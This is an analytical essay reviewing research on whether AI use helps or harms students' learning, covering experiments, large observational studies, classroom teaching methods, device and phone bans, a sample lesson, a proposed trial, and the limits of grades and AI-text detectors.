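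Software engineer Sean Goedecke raises several objections to Shen and Tamkin's study in *How does AI impact skill formation?* About half of the AI group retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it. Excluding the retypers, he calculates, the AI users were 25% faster. The retypers learned no more than the people who pasted, so this objection weakens the finding about speed but not the one about learning. He also notes that the model was old and that the participants had little reason to learn the library, since Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could.

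Goedecke's best objection is that people who work faster also get more practice. If developers learned only 75% as much from each task with AI, they would learn as much overall by doing a third more tasks. Developers may or may not do that many more tasks, but the argument doesn't apply well to school, where students who finish their homework early don't usually get more.

In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people complied. Liu and colleagues, who also recruited online, asked people not to use AI on the test. Undetected cheating in that study would probably have made the difference between the groups look smaller.

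### Ordinary homework

An hour-long experiment is not much like a school year. Two large studies follow students who used AI, or probably did, in their normal work. These studies are more realistic than the experiments, but they provide less certainty about causes.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform, from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, with graph problems, which make the student read a plot and move its parts on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

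Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI alone. On a related college placement test, students also got faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

The researchers then looked at how well students answered questions under supervision. On randomly assigned questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would previously have got a question right, about 53% would now. The margin of error runs from roughly 46% to just under 60%, so the drop could be large or trivial. On the unsupervised version, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same question from 60% to about 74%.

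The study did not observe anyone using AI. FutureEd's *From the Field* points out that a general decline in mathematics, for instance after the pandemic, should have lowered scores on graph problems too, but a decline in reading would hurt word problems in particular. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation predicts both a fall under supervision and a rise without it. Two causes together might, if students now read less well and also cheat when unsupervised. The people who practised on the platform were also not the ones who took the placement test. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

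The largest study that tracks AI adoption directly comes from China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. The students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in a student's scores after starting with the change over the same months among students who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

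The average loss was 27% in social science subjects such as politics and geography, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese, according to The Decoder. Lower secondary students lost more than older ones. Strömberg and colleagues found the losses concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who appeared to outsource their homework, finishing it unusually fast and getting high marks. AI users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

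These effects are very large. If the 20% loss is a share of the score, it would take a student from 70 marks to 56. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so some of the loss may have another cause. For example, a student who was losing interest in school might start using AI and also do worse in exams. Still, unlike the short experiments, the study covers ordinary homework, real exams and more than two years of data, and it found the kind of loss we would expect from the Turkish experiment.

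### Trials in which AI helped

The strongest contrary evidence comes from an experiment with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay about it. They randomly assigned each room to have access to ChatGPT or to work without AI, and proctors supervised both groups. Everyone then took a short test without AI or notes, and returned a week later to take another test and write another essay, also unaided.

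Students with access to ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 standard deviations). Graders also rated their second essays, written without AI, 0.24 standard deviations higher, though the evidence for this is weaker. About 30% of those with access didn't use it, so the benefit to those who did was probably larger.

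The laboratory results probably differ from those of the Chinese study because both groups in the laboratory worked for nearly all of the 35 minutes, so AI could not shorten their study time. The students with ChatGPT spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. Students doing ordinary homework can take the answer and stop working, and those who did so in China seem to have suffered most of the loss. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

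They also describe a simple model of the choice students face. AI helps a student who uses it as a tutor, because they learn more from each minute of reading. But if a student has the AI write the essay, their own effort no longer improves the grade, so they put in less and learn less. Students delegate when the AI's essay is good enough compared with what they would have written, and those who care more about knowledge need a better AI essay before they delegate. It seems to follow that better AI should lead more students to delegate, and that a test they must take alone should lead fewer to do so. Such a test is Karpathy's incentive, and a similar incentive could have affected this experiment, because students' pay depended on how well they did.

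AI tutors built for teaching have done better still. In a Harvard physics trial that Kestin and colleagues published in 2025, each undergraduate learned one topic from a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a class where students worked actively on the material. They learned more from the tutor, at least when tested straight away. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* notes that the lessons were short and that the trial does not show what students would retain or how they would do over a semester. The result is awkward for advocates of device-free lessons because the tutor was compared with good classroom teaching, in which students were already doing the thinking.

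Newer trials cover schools and more recent models. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, which English students take at about 16, revised either with an AI tutor called Medly or as usual. The tutor group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the control group 11.39, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 pupils who started never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the control group. The true benefit would be larger than measured if the pupils who dropped out were the least motivated, since losing them would raise the control group's average. It would be smaller if keen pupils left because they had hoped for the AI.

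*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors decided what to teach and wrote their own practice problems from two general prompts. The control group watched unrelated videos, so the study cannot show that an AI tutor works better than an hour of solving problems alone. The researchers also excluded sessions in which students made little effort or often switched browser tabs. That is sensible for measuring the quality of the teaching, but it means the results are weak evidence of how much a bored teenager would learn at home.

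An earlier generation of models produced similar results. In Pardos and Bhandari's *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people practised algebra or statistics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with human hints.

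### Why the pooled averages look so good

Meta-analyses tend to be more favourable than the studies in Turkey and China. Fan cites one from 2025 that found an average gain of 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT, which would be very large for almost any teaching method. Another, published in 2026 and limited to mathematics, found a gain of 0.42, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. It also found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

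The bigger problem is how the studies measure learning. In the Turkish experiment, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by about 0.48 standard deviations and lowered exam scores by about 0.19. A meta-analysis could therefore show a benefit or a harm for the same students on the same day, depending on which score it used. Reviews that separate the two kinds of outcome find a short-term boost and uncertain benefits afterwards. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards for detecting an effect.

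*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies at universities, found that the benefits did not differ significantly by type of test, length of study or version of the model. The benefits may be robust, or the studies may be too few and too small to reveal a difference. The model versions compared, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are also both obsolete.

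### What usage data cannot settle

Fan argues that AI companies' records of millions of conversations can't show, without an experiment, whether learning with AI leaves people less able to work without it. In Anthropic's data from more than four million conversations, people work with the AI (57%) more often than they hand work to it (43%). A separate set of about 575,000 student conversations classes nearly half as "Direct", in which the student gives an instruction and takes the result. Neither dataset measures what people could do afterwards.

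Suppose two students each ask an AI for the answer to question 4. One has already solved it and wants to check, and the other copies the answer without reading it. The records of their requests look the same. A difference in what they learned would show only if someone tested both students a month later without AI.

Fan calls the difference between what the records show and what schools need to know the stock–formation gap. Stock is the expertise people already have, and formation is how learners acquire it. Usage data mostly come from people who already have skills. In Fan's reanalysis, average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that need little preparation. So the data can show that an experienced engineer is getting more done, but not whether a trainee is becoming an engineer. Experiments measure formation directly,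 but on at most about a thousand people at a time.

It is hard to link how students use AI to how well they work without it. Fan tried, using a public collection of 181 university students' AI conversations and course grades. The students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, and there were too few students to compare types of user. Fan concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify a claim about whole populations in either direction. The Chinese study comes closer to supporting one than anything on Fan's list, because it combines long-term exam results with a very large sample, but it has to infer how students used AI from how quickly they finished their homework.

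### Answers, hints and attempts

The findings agree better than the headlines suggest, because most of the harm appears among people who use AI to get answers. In the large fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%. The AI can hardly have helped them if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The same may be partly true of the people who asked for hints, although the groups had scored much alike on three easy pretest problems.

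Contractor and Reyes found the same pattern. Students who had ChatGPT write their essays submitted work rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but when they wrote without AI a week later, they did no better than the control group. The same difficulty applies here, because only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, worked this way throughout.

To avoid self-selection, researchers have to decide how people use the AI. Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments that did this by giving learners the same tool and steering some of them towards using it as a tutor.

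| What the researchers changed | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions that stop the AI giving answers (the Turkish experiment) | +0.18 standard deviations |
| Written guidance for learners, first trial | +0.22 |
| Written guidance for learners, second trial | No gain, although learners pasted fewer questions |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
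| A tutor that supports learners step by step | No detectable difference |

AI that withholds answers therefore usually helps students more than AI that gives answers, but this doesn't show that they do better than they would without AI. In the Turkish experiment, the 0.18 gain brought the tutor group back to the level of students with no AI.

Researchers have done less direct testing of whether learners should attempt a problem before asking AI for help. In the most encouraging trial that Fan reviews, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Responding with empathy is a different skill from algebra, and the trial did not compare attempting first with asking first. Fan proposes an experiment that would use the same model throughout and vary only whether it gives answers,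 gives hints, comments on an attempt or grades one.

Beginners seem to need more help than a policy of withholding everything would give them. In a semester-long trial of 329 students, also in Fan's review, 27.5% revised their work when AI feedback told them what to change and asked them to reflect, compared with 12.1% when it only asked them to reflect. Many of the novices did not know what to do with a question. In a study of patent lawyers, practising with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. School students are nearly all beginners, and the beginners in Li's statistics experiment were the least likely to notice when a chatbot misled them.

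Premise 4 therefore holds for students who let AI do the work, but not for many who use it to explain things. The harm from unrestricted access depends on how many students fall into each group. Roughly 80% of the AI users in the Chinese study seemed to outsource their homework, while only 36% of those in the supervised laboratory had ChatGPT do any of their writing. Homework is much more like the setting of the Chinese study, so the premise is probably right about the conditions Karpathy had in mind. It is a much weaker reason to keep a well-designed tutor out of a supervised classroom.

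### Years of use

Nobody has randomly assigned students to several years of learning with or without AI, and probably nobody will. The longest delay before an unaided test in the randomised trials discussed here is 45 days. In that study, which Fan summarises, 120 undergraduates studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test. If the full loss takes two years to appear, as the Chinese result suggests, short trials may miss most of it. The loss could also shrink over time if students learn to use AI better as the novelty fades, or if teachers adapt.

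It is also unknown whether students who fall behind can catch up. A student who relied on a chatbot for algebra at 14 might need only a month of unaided practice at 16, or might be unable to learn the math that depends on algebra. The colonoscopy studies raise the same question about experienced doctors, but those doctors had the skill before they used AI, and the student may never have learned it.

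The tools have changed faster than the research. The major chatbots now have learning modes that are supposed to guide students instead of answering them, but Fan found no public evaluation, up to mid-2026, of what students learn from them. Students can leave these modes with one click. Most of the experiments used chat windows, where a person has to read the question and type something. AI agents can now finish and submit the homework on their own.

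Almost all of these studies also measured whether people could solve problems, because that is easy to grade. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions came closest to testing whether people could find a mistake in someone else's work. The safety argument for device-free work depends on a link between these two skills, but a student who scores five points lower on an algebra exam may or may not be worse at noticing that an AI has used the wrong formula.

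## Does solving problems in class without devices build lasting skill?

The fifth premise combines solving problems in class with removing devices, but a teacher could do either without the other. Researchers have mostly studied the two changes separately, and their results favour solving problems much more than removing devices.

### Recalling instead of rereading

Retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again, strengthens memory more than rereading does. Psychologists call this the testing effect. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke in which people read one passage twice, and read another once and then took a test on it. A week later they remembered the tested passage substantially better, although they had predicted the opposite.

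Recalling material also seems to help people learn what they study next. In another experiment, two groups studied five lists of words. One group took a test after every list, while the other did mathematics problems after each of the first four. The group tested on every list recalled twice as many words from the fifth.

In one survey, 68% of students said they quizzed themselves to find out how well they knew the material, and only 18% because they learned more that way than by rereading. In an experiment where people chose how to review a passage, most reread it, although those who took a test remembered it better. This is an argument for quizzing in class, where the teacher decides how students spend the time.

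Yang and colleagues pooled 222 classroom studies with 48,478 students, from primary school to university. Students who took regular quizzes later scored about half a standard deviation higher than students who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, this moves a student from the middle of the class to the 69th percentile. But the benefit depended on what the other students did instead. It was 0.61 standard deviations when they did nothing extra, 0.33 when they reread the material, and 0.095 when they did other demanding work, such as summarising or drawing concept maps. The last difference is small enough to be chance, so although quizzing clearly beats rereading, it may be no better than other activities that make students think.

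Quizzes helped both on exams that required problem solving (0.45) and on exams about facts (0.52). They worked about equally well whether or not they counted towards the grade, so a teacher who only wants students to practise doesn't have to mark the quizzes. Paper quizzes worked no better than quizzes on computers or clickers, the handheld devices students use to answer questions in lectures.

Yang and colleagues looked for publication bias in five ways and found little. They also compare their result with the average effect of only 0.06 in 141 high-quality randomised trials in education. They take the difference as a sign that quizzing is unusually effective, but it may also arise because large, strict trials produce smaller effects than ordinary classroom studies.

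### Spacing, correction and a first attempt

Spacing means spreading practice over days or weeks. Yang and colleagues counted how often quizzes covered the same material, but did not measure the gaps between quizzes. The gain was 0.44 standard deviations when the material was covered once, 0.60 when it was covered twice, and 0.64 when it was covered three or more times. This fits the idea that returning to a topic helps, though some of the gain may come from more practice rather than from spacing.

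Quizzes produced a gain of 0.54 when students saw the right answers afterwards, compared with 0.37 when they did not. A teacher who walks round the room can also correct the step where a student went wrong, before the student repeats the mistake on later problems.

Students may also learn more from an explanation if they have already tried the problem and failed, which researchers call productive failure. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) pooled 53 studies that compared giving students a problem before a lesson with giving it afterward. Students who tried the problem first did moderately better. Quizzes before a lesson, which also ask for answers students have not yet learned, produced a smaller gain of 0.19 standard deviations in the review by Yang and colleagues.

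### Active learning in university science

Active learning is a broad term for classes in which students do things instead of only listening. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 studies of university courses. Exam scores were 0.47 standard deviations higher with active learning than with lectures, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 68th percentile. With lectures, 33.8% of students failed or withdrew, compared with 21.8% with active learning.

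The gains appeared in every science subject and at every class size, and were largest in classes of 50 or fewer. But the comparison was with continuous lecturing, and school mathematics lessons usually include some exercises already, so they have less to gain. The instructors who used active learning had volunteered to, and Freeman and colleagues say it is unclear whether reluctant instructors would get the same results. Only 16 of the exam studies assigned students at random or had the same students try both methods, although their average gain of 0.51 was close to that of the other studies.

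The definition also covers a wide range of courses, from those where students answered clicker questions for 10% to 15% of the time to those with no lectures at all. Freeman and colleagues had too little data to say whether more activity produced more learning. A later study, *Evidence-based teaching practices correlate with increased exam performance in biology*, found higher exam scores in courses where students spent more class time working on the material, worked in small groups, or were called on at random. These are correlations, and better teachers may do more of all three.

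Pooling studies of a single, well-defined method gives a more modest result. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* found a gain of 0.29 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The failure rate still fell from 35.7% to 22.3%, almost the same drop as in the broader review.

### A trial in which the gain faded

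*Effects of the Flipped Classroom* (Setren, Greenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of something very close to moving problem solving into class. In a flipped classroom, students watch the lecture on video at home and do exercises in class with the instructor. The trial included 1,300 students in 51 mathematics sections and 29 economics sections at West Point, the American military academy.

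Education Week (2019) reported that mathematics students in the flipped sections scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the unit quiz, but both groups did equally well on the end-of-course test. In economics, the flipped sections showed no gain. The mathematics instructors were more enthusiastic about the method and gave more class time to group work, which may explain the difference between the subjects.

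The method also widened the gap between stronger and weaker students, and that effect lasted. This is possibly because a flipped class relies on students preparing at home, and stronger students may prepare better. Karpathy's proposal also leaves much of the learning to be done at home, so it could widen the gap too.

The trial matters because most of the other evidence concerns exams taken during or at the end of a course. Quizzing programmes that lasted longer than a semester produced gains at least as large as those from shorter programmes, so the benefit doesn't seem to wear off while the quizzes continue. None of these studies shows whether students keep the benefit for years after the quizzes stop.

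### Beginners need to see how it is done

A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out step by step. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* pooled 55 studies, from primary school to university, and found that worked examples raised performance by 0.48 standard deviations. They were compared with standard practice, such as solving problems, according to the University of Delaware, where three of the paper's four authors worked. So the method that did worse was often solving problems, which is what students would do under the device-free proposal.

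How much help students need depends on what they already know. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support, by about half a standard deviation, while those who already knew a good deal learned more with less.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that students should try a problem first, because the studies made different comparisons. In the studies of productive failure, every student got a lesson shortly before or after the attempt. A beginner left alone with a page of exercises gets no lesson, and may spend the hour practising a wrong method or stuck on the first question. The useful sequence is probably a short attempt, then a clear example, then practice with help that the teacher gradually withdraws.

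A school that only takes away AI should therefore not expect much. In the Turkish experiment, even the classes that practised without devices averaged only 32% on the exam. The exam may have been hard, but not having a chatbot did not make those sessions good lessons.

### Laptops at West Point

The best evidence on removing devices from a class also comes from West Point. Carter, Greenberg and Walker (2017), in *The impact of computer usage on academic performance*, randomly assigned 50 sections of an introductory economics course, with 726 students, to one of three policies. The first banned laptops and tablets, the second allowed both, and the third allowed only tablets lying flat on the desk, where the instructor could see the screen. Every instructor taught at least one section with devices and one without. The academy bans mobile phones in all classes, so the trial didn't test their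 effect.

Students in sections that allowed laptops scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on the final exam than students in sections without devices, and those in sections that allowed only flat tablets scored 0.17 lower. *Should Professors Ban Laptops?*, Carter and colleagues' account of the trial in Education Next, gives average scores of 72.9% without devices, 71.4% with flat tablets and 70.5% with no restrictions. Everyone took the exam on a computer, so the exam format does not explain why the students without devices did better.

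The loss in the tablet sections was about the same as in the unrestricted sections, even though only 39% of students used a device in the lessons when instructors kept a record, compared with 81% in the unrestricted sections. The estimates are too imprecise to tell the two losses apart, but other people's screens may also be a problem. Carter and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which students who could see a classmate multitasking on a laptop scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension test. However, other researchers found no effect of where students sat in a real course with laptop-free seating zones.

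The 2015 trial measured the effect of having a device available for notes in a class of about 15 motivated students. We cannot tell from it whether the harm came from distraction, worse notes or something else. The students had no chatbot, so the trial did not test what happens when a device can also do the work.

### Phone bans

School phone bans offer a much larger test. In an English study that Carter and colleagues cite, bans were associated with a gain of 0.07 standard deviations in exam scores. Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025) reports on a study of Florida's 2023 ban, which compared schools where students had used phones most before the ban with schools where they had used them least. In the second year, scores on the main spring test rose by 1.1 percentiles more in the schools that had used phones most.

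Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied American schools that made students lock their phones in pouches. They compared schools that adopted the pouches at different times, using phone location data, surveys and test scores. According to Zaske (2026), writing for Stanford, the comparison covered three years and more than 43,000 middle and high schools. The pouches reduced phone use. Whiteboard Advisors, a consultancy, reports that the share of students using phones in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61% to 13%.

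The average effect on test scores was close to zero, with a modest gain in high schools, mainly in mathematics, and a small loss in middle schools. Suspensions rose by an average of 16% in the first year and then returned to normal, according to Education Week (2026). Students' well-being fell at first and later improved. Allcott and colleagues found little evidence that students thought they paid more attention in class.

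The large drop in phone use did surprisingly little for learning. One possible explanation is that students without phones still need something worthwhile to do, which a ban doesn't provide. Another is that many of the schools without pouches restricted phones in other ways, in which case the study measured the advantage of pouches over milder rules. Students whose phones are locked in pouches can also still use school laptops and any AI available on them.

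The table puts the main results on one scale. The last column assumes scores follow a bell curve and shows where a student who would otherwise be in the middle of the group would end up.

| Change | Compared with | Gain (standard deviations) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular quizzes | No extra activity | 0.61 | 73rd |
| Regular quizzes | Rereading | 0.33 | 63rd |
| Regular quizzes | Other demanding study | 0.095 | 54th |
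| Active learning in university science | Lectures | 0.47 | 68th |
| Worked examples in mathematics | Usual practice, such as solving problems | 0.48 | 68th |
| Banning laptops and tablets in class | Allowing both | 0.18 | 57th |
| Banning phones in English schools | No ban | 0.07 | 53rd |
| Phone pouches in American schools | No pouches | About 0 | 50th |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because tests that teachers write to match a lesson usually show bigger gains than state exams. This difference in tests explains some of the gap between the teaching methods and the phone bans, but probably not all of it.

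### What removing devices protects

Studies of phone and laptop bans mostly test whether removing a distraction helps. Chatbots raise a separate problem because they let students skip the work they would have learned from. Yang and colleagues found in their review that quizzes on computers worked as well as quizzes on paper, but they searched for studies in 2019, when students could not paste a question into a chatbot and get a good answer. Recall strengthens memory only if students do it themselves, and today a computer quiz with open internet access may not require them to recall anything.

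The case for combining the two changes is that students learn by solving problems, and removing devices makes sure they do the solving. The Turkish experiment supports this, since the plain chatbot harmed learning. But students who used the hint-giving tutor did about as well as those who used books and notes, so taking away every device is not the only way to make sure students do the work themselves.

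*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on a much larger trial, with 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and the tools varied widely. Students learned more, as measured by supervised, in-person exams. This weakens any claim that AI has no place in a course that builds unaided competence. It doesn't show that the tools would work better than a well-taught class without devices, because the trial was not designed to compare the two.

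At Rowan University in New Jersey, students in a final-year business course turn off their phones and laptops for part of some classes. They think about a problem alone, discuss it in teams, report to the class, and only then compare their conclusions with an AI's. Robert Fleming, who teaches there, writes in AACSB's *‘Technology Timeouts’ Revitalize Critical Thinking* (2026) that the students' decisions are typically better than the AI's and that they become more confident. He gives no measurements, and he is judging his own course. But the order makes sense, because students who form their own view first are less likely to adopt the AI's.

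### One class, minute by minute

A teacher might apply these findings in a single 75-minute lesson for 24 students on how to interpret a positive test result.

| Minutes | What students do | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Answer four questions from memory on paper | Retrieval, spacing, first attempt |
| 10–25 | Follow a worked example | Support for beginners |
| 25–50 | Solve problems in pairs at the board | Practice with immediate correction |
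| 50–62 | Solve one problem alone | Retrieval without a partner's help |
| 62–75 | Correct their own work with the teacher | Correction |

The quiz has four questions. One comes from the last lesson and one from a month ago, to space the practice. The third checks a skill that students will need today, such as finding 90% of 20. The fourth is new. A disease affects 2% of people. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but also wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease? Many students will probably write 90%. Nobody marks the quiz, and the teacher gives the answers to the first three questions straight away.

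The teacher solves the fourth question by imagining 1,000 people. Twenty have the disease, and the test flags 18 of them. Of the 980 who don't, the test wrongly flags 98. Only 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, so a person who tests positive has about a 16% chance of having the disease. Students who wrote 90% now know that they missed the healthy people the test flagged.

Pairs of students solve this problem at the board. A fifth of all emails are spam, and a filter blocks 95% of the spam and 5% of the genuine mail. What share of the blocked emails is genuine? Out of 1,000 emails, the filter blocks 190 that are spam and 40 that are genuine, so the answer is 40 out of 230, or about 17%. Pairs who finish early work out the share for the same filter if only 2% of emails are spam, and it rises to 72%.

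With 12 pairs and 25 minutes, the teacher has about two minutes for each pair. Since everyone writes on a board, the teacher can see from across the room who is stuck. A class of 200 would need more teachers, or its students would get less correction.

In any pair, one student may have done most of the thinking, so each student now solves a problem alone. In this problem, one in ten essays is AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. What share of the flagged essays did students write themselves? Out of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 90 written by AI and 45 written by students, so students wrote 45 of the 135 flagged essays, or one in three.

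The teacher goes through the solution and the two most common mistakes, and students correct their own work in writing. Whatever most students got wrong goes into next week's quiz.

Before this lesson, the teacher can ask AI to draft problems and then check them, and students can ask it to explain percentages if they are rusty. Afterwards, students can ask it where their reasoning went wrong, or for more problems of the same kind. The teacher could also hand out three AI solutions to a new problem, one of which leaves out the healthy people, and ask students to find the mistaken one. Some of the studies of worked examples used deliberately incorrect ones.

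Researchers have tested the methods used in this lesson, but not the whole lesson. Adding up the effects in the table above would not predict what the lesson would achieve, because the methods overlap. For example, students who have just studied a worked example and solved three problems have less to gain from a quiz.

### The missing trial

A limited search found no trial that compares device-free lessons with lessons where students may use AI and then measures how well the students catch an AI's errors. The claim that device-free practice makes people better at overseeing AI is therefore inferred from separate findings that practice improves problem solving and that people who know a field tend to catch more errors in it.

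The inference could fail because practice helps most with tasks that resemble it. Yang and colleagues found a gain of 0.53 when the exam used the same question format as the quizzes, and 0.40 when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to short answer. Finding a mistake in someone else's fluent solution is a bigger change than that, and it also requires the student to suspect that something is wrong.

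Existing experiments contain parts of the trial. One experiment in Contractor and Reyes's review took place in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, where some classes used an AI tutor from Google in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks and others had their usual teaching. It could have supplied the right groups, but the studies in the review measured how well students did on tests without AI, not how well they caught the AI's errors.

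*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to the right test. Children designed their own chatbots, and whenever a design scored poorly on qualities such as clarity, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. This let the researchers study how the children noticed and responded to errors. But every child used the same system, so there was no device-free group, and children with weaker designs encountered more errors.

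A proper trial could randomly assign classes to three versions of the same lessons, with the same problems and amount of teaching. Students would have no devices in one version, could use an ordinary chatbot in another, and could use an AI tutor that gives hints but no answers in the third. Keeping the problems the same would separate the effect of the devices from the effect of solving problems in class.

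At the end of term and again some months later, every student would take two tests. In the first, they would solve problems unaided. In the second, they would read solutions from an AI, some with planted errors, and identify the wrong ones. The errors should include arithmetic mistakes, a formula that doesn't fit the problem, and a correct answer to a different question, since the device-free students might get better at finding only some kinds.

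Researchers could score the second test with d′, the measure Gan and Gan use for reviewers, so that students can't raise their scores by flagging every solution. A student who flags 60% of the wrong solutions and 20% of the right ones has a d′ of about 1.10. A student who flags 80% of the wrong solutions and 50% of the right ones has a d′ of 0.84. The second student catches more errors but is worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

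The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 students in each if they assign students individually. They need more if they assign whole classes, because classmates resemble each other and each extra one adds less information. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25 students, the number rises to about 1,800 students, or 72 classes, in each group. Three groups would need around 5,400 students. Testing students beforehand would reduce that number, and the trial at 19 universities had more than 5,400.

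The most informative result might be that the device-free students solved more problems on their own but were no better at spotting the AI's errors. Schools would still have a good reason to use the method, but the result would not support the claim that device-free classes prepare people to oversee AI. If the students who had used a chatbot all term caught more of the errors, perhaps because they had learned what its mistakes look like, advocates would have to change the lessons, for instance by adding regular practice at finding errors.

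## Why test students where they cannot turn to AI?

Tests without devices could be worth having even if device-free lessons taught students nothing extra. Employers, universities and later teachers use grades to judge what a student can do. The sixth premise is that a grade supports this judgement only if the student earned it without access to AI, and that the prospect of an unaided test gives students a strong reason to learn. The claim about grades is more secure than the claim about motivation.

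### What a grade is evidence of

A high mark is stronger evidence of a skill when students without the skill are less likely to get one. Suppose 60 of the 100 students in a course can do calculus. In a supervised exam, 80% of those 60 get an A, and so do 10% of the other 40, through luck or by memorising the right examples. That makes 48 A's for students who can do calculus and 4 for students who can't, so an employer who sees an A can be 92% sure that the student can do calculus.

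If the course grades homework instead, and AI always earns an A, the value of the grade depends on how many students use AI.

| Students who use AI | A's among the 60 who can do calculus | A's among the 40 who cannot | Chance that a student with an A can do calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| Half of each group | 54 | 22 | 71% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 60% |

When every student uses AI, an employer learns nothing from the grade, because a student with an A has a 60% chance of being able to do calculus, the same as any student in the class. When half use it, honest students lose out. In a class of 100, six students who can do calculus and worked alone miss an A, while 20 who cannot do it get one by using AI.

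The calculation concerns what students can do unaided. If an employer only wants to know whether someone can produce a good report with the usual tools, work done with AI may be good evidence. Removing the tools can even make a test less valid. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from the regulator of school exams and other qualifications in England, gives the example of a test of research skills, in which students without internet access cannot show the full range of those skills.

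### Why detectors do not repair the grade

A university could keep grading homework and use a detector to catch students who cheat with AI. That would restore the top row of the table only if the detector rarely missed AI work and almost never flagged honest students' work, and these two aims conflict.

A very good detector, with a d′ of 3 on the scale that Gan and Gan use for reviewers, would catch 75% of AI-written essays if it were set to flag 1% of honest ones. At a university whose students hand in 200,000 honest essays a year, that would mean 2,000 false flags. A stricter cut-off that flags one honest essay in 10,000 would reduce the false flags to 20, but the detector would then catch only 24% of AI-written essays.

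Small error rates also add up for each student. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 essays during a degree has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. If the detector instead tends to flag a particular style of writing, fewer students face false accusations, but those students face them repeatedly.

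Students can also evade a detector by rewriting the AI's text, or by asking the AI for an outline and filling it in themselves. In mathematics there may be nothing to detect, because a correct answer looks the same whether a student or an AI found it.

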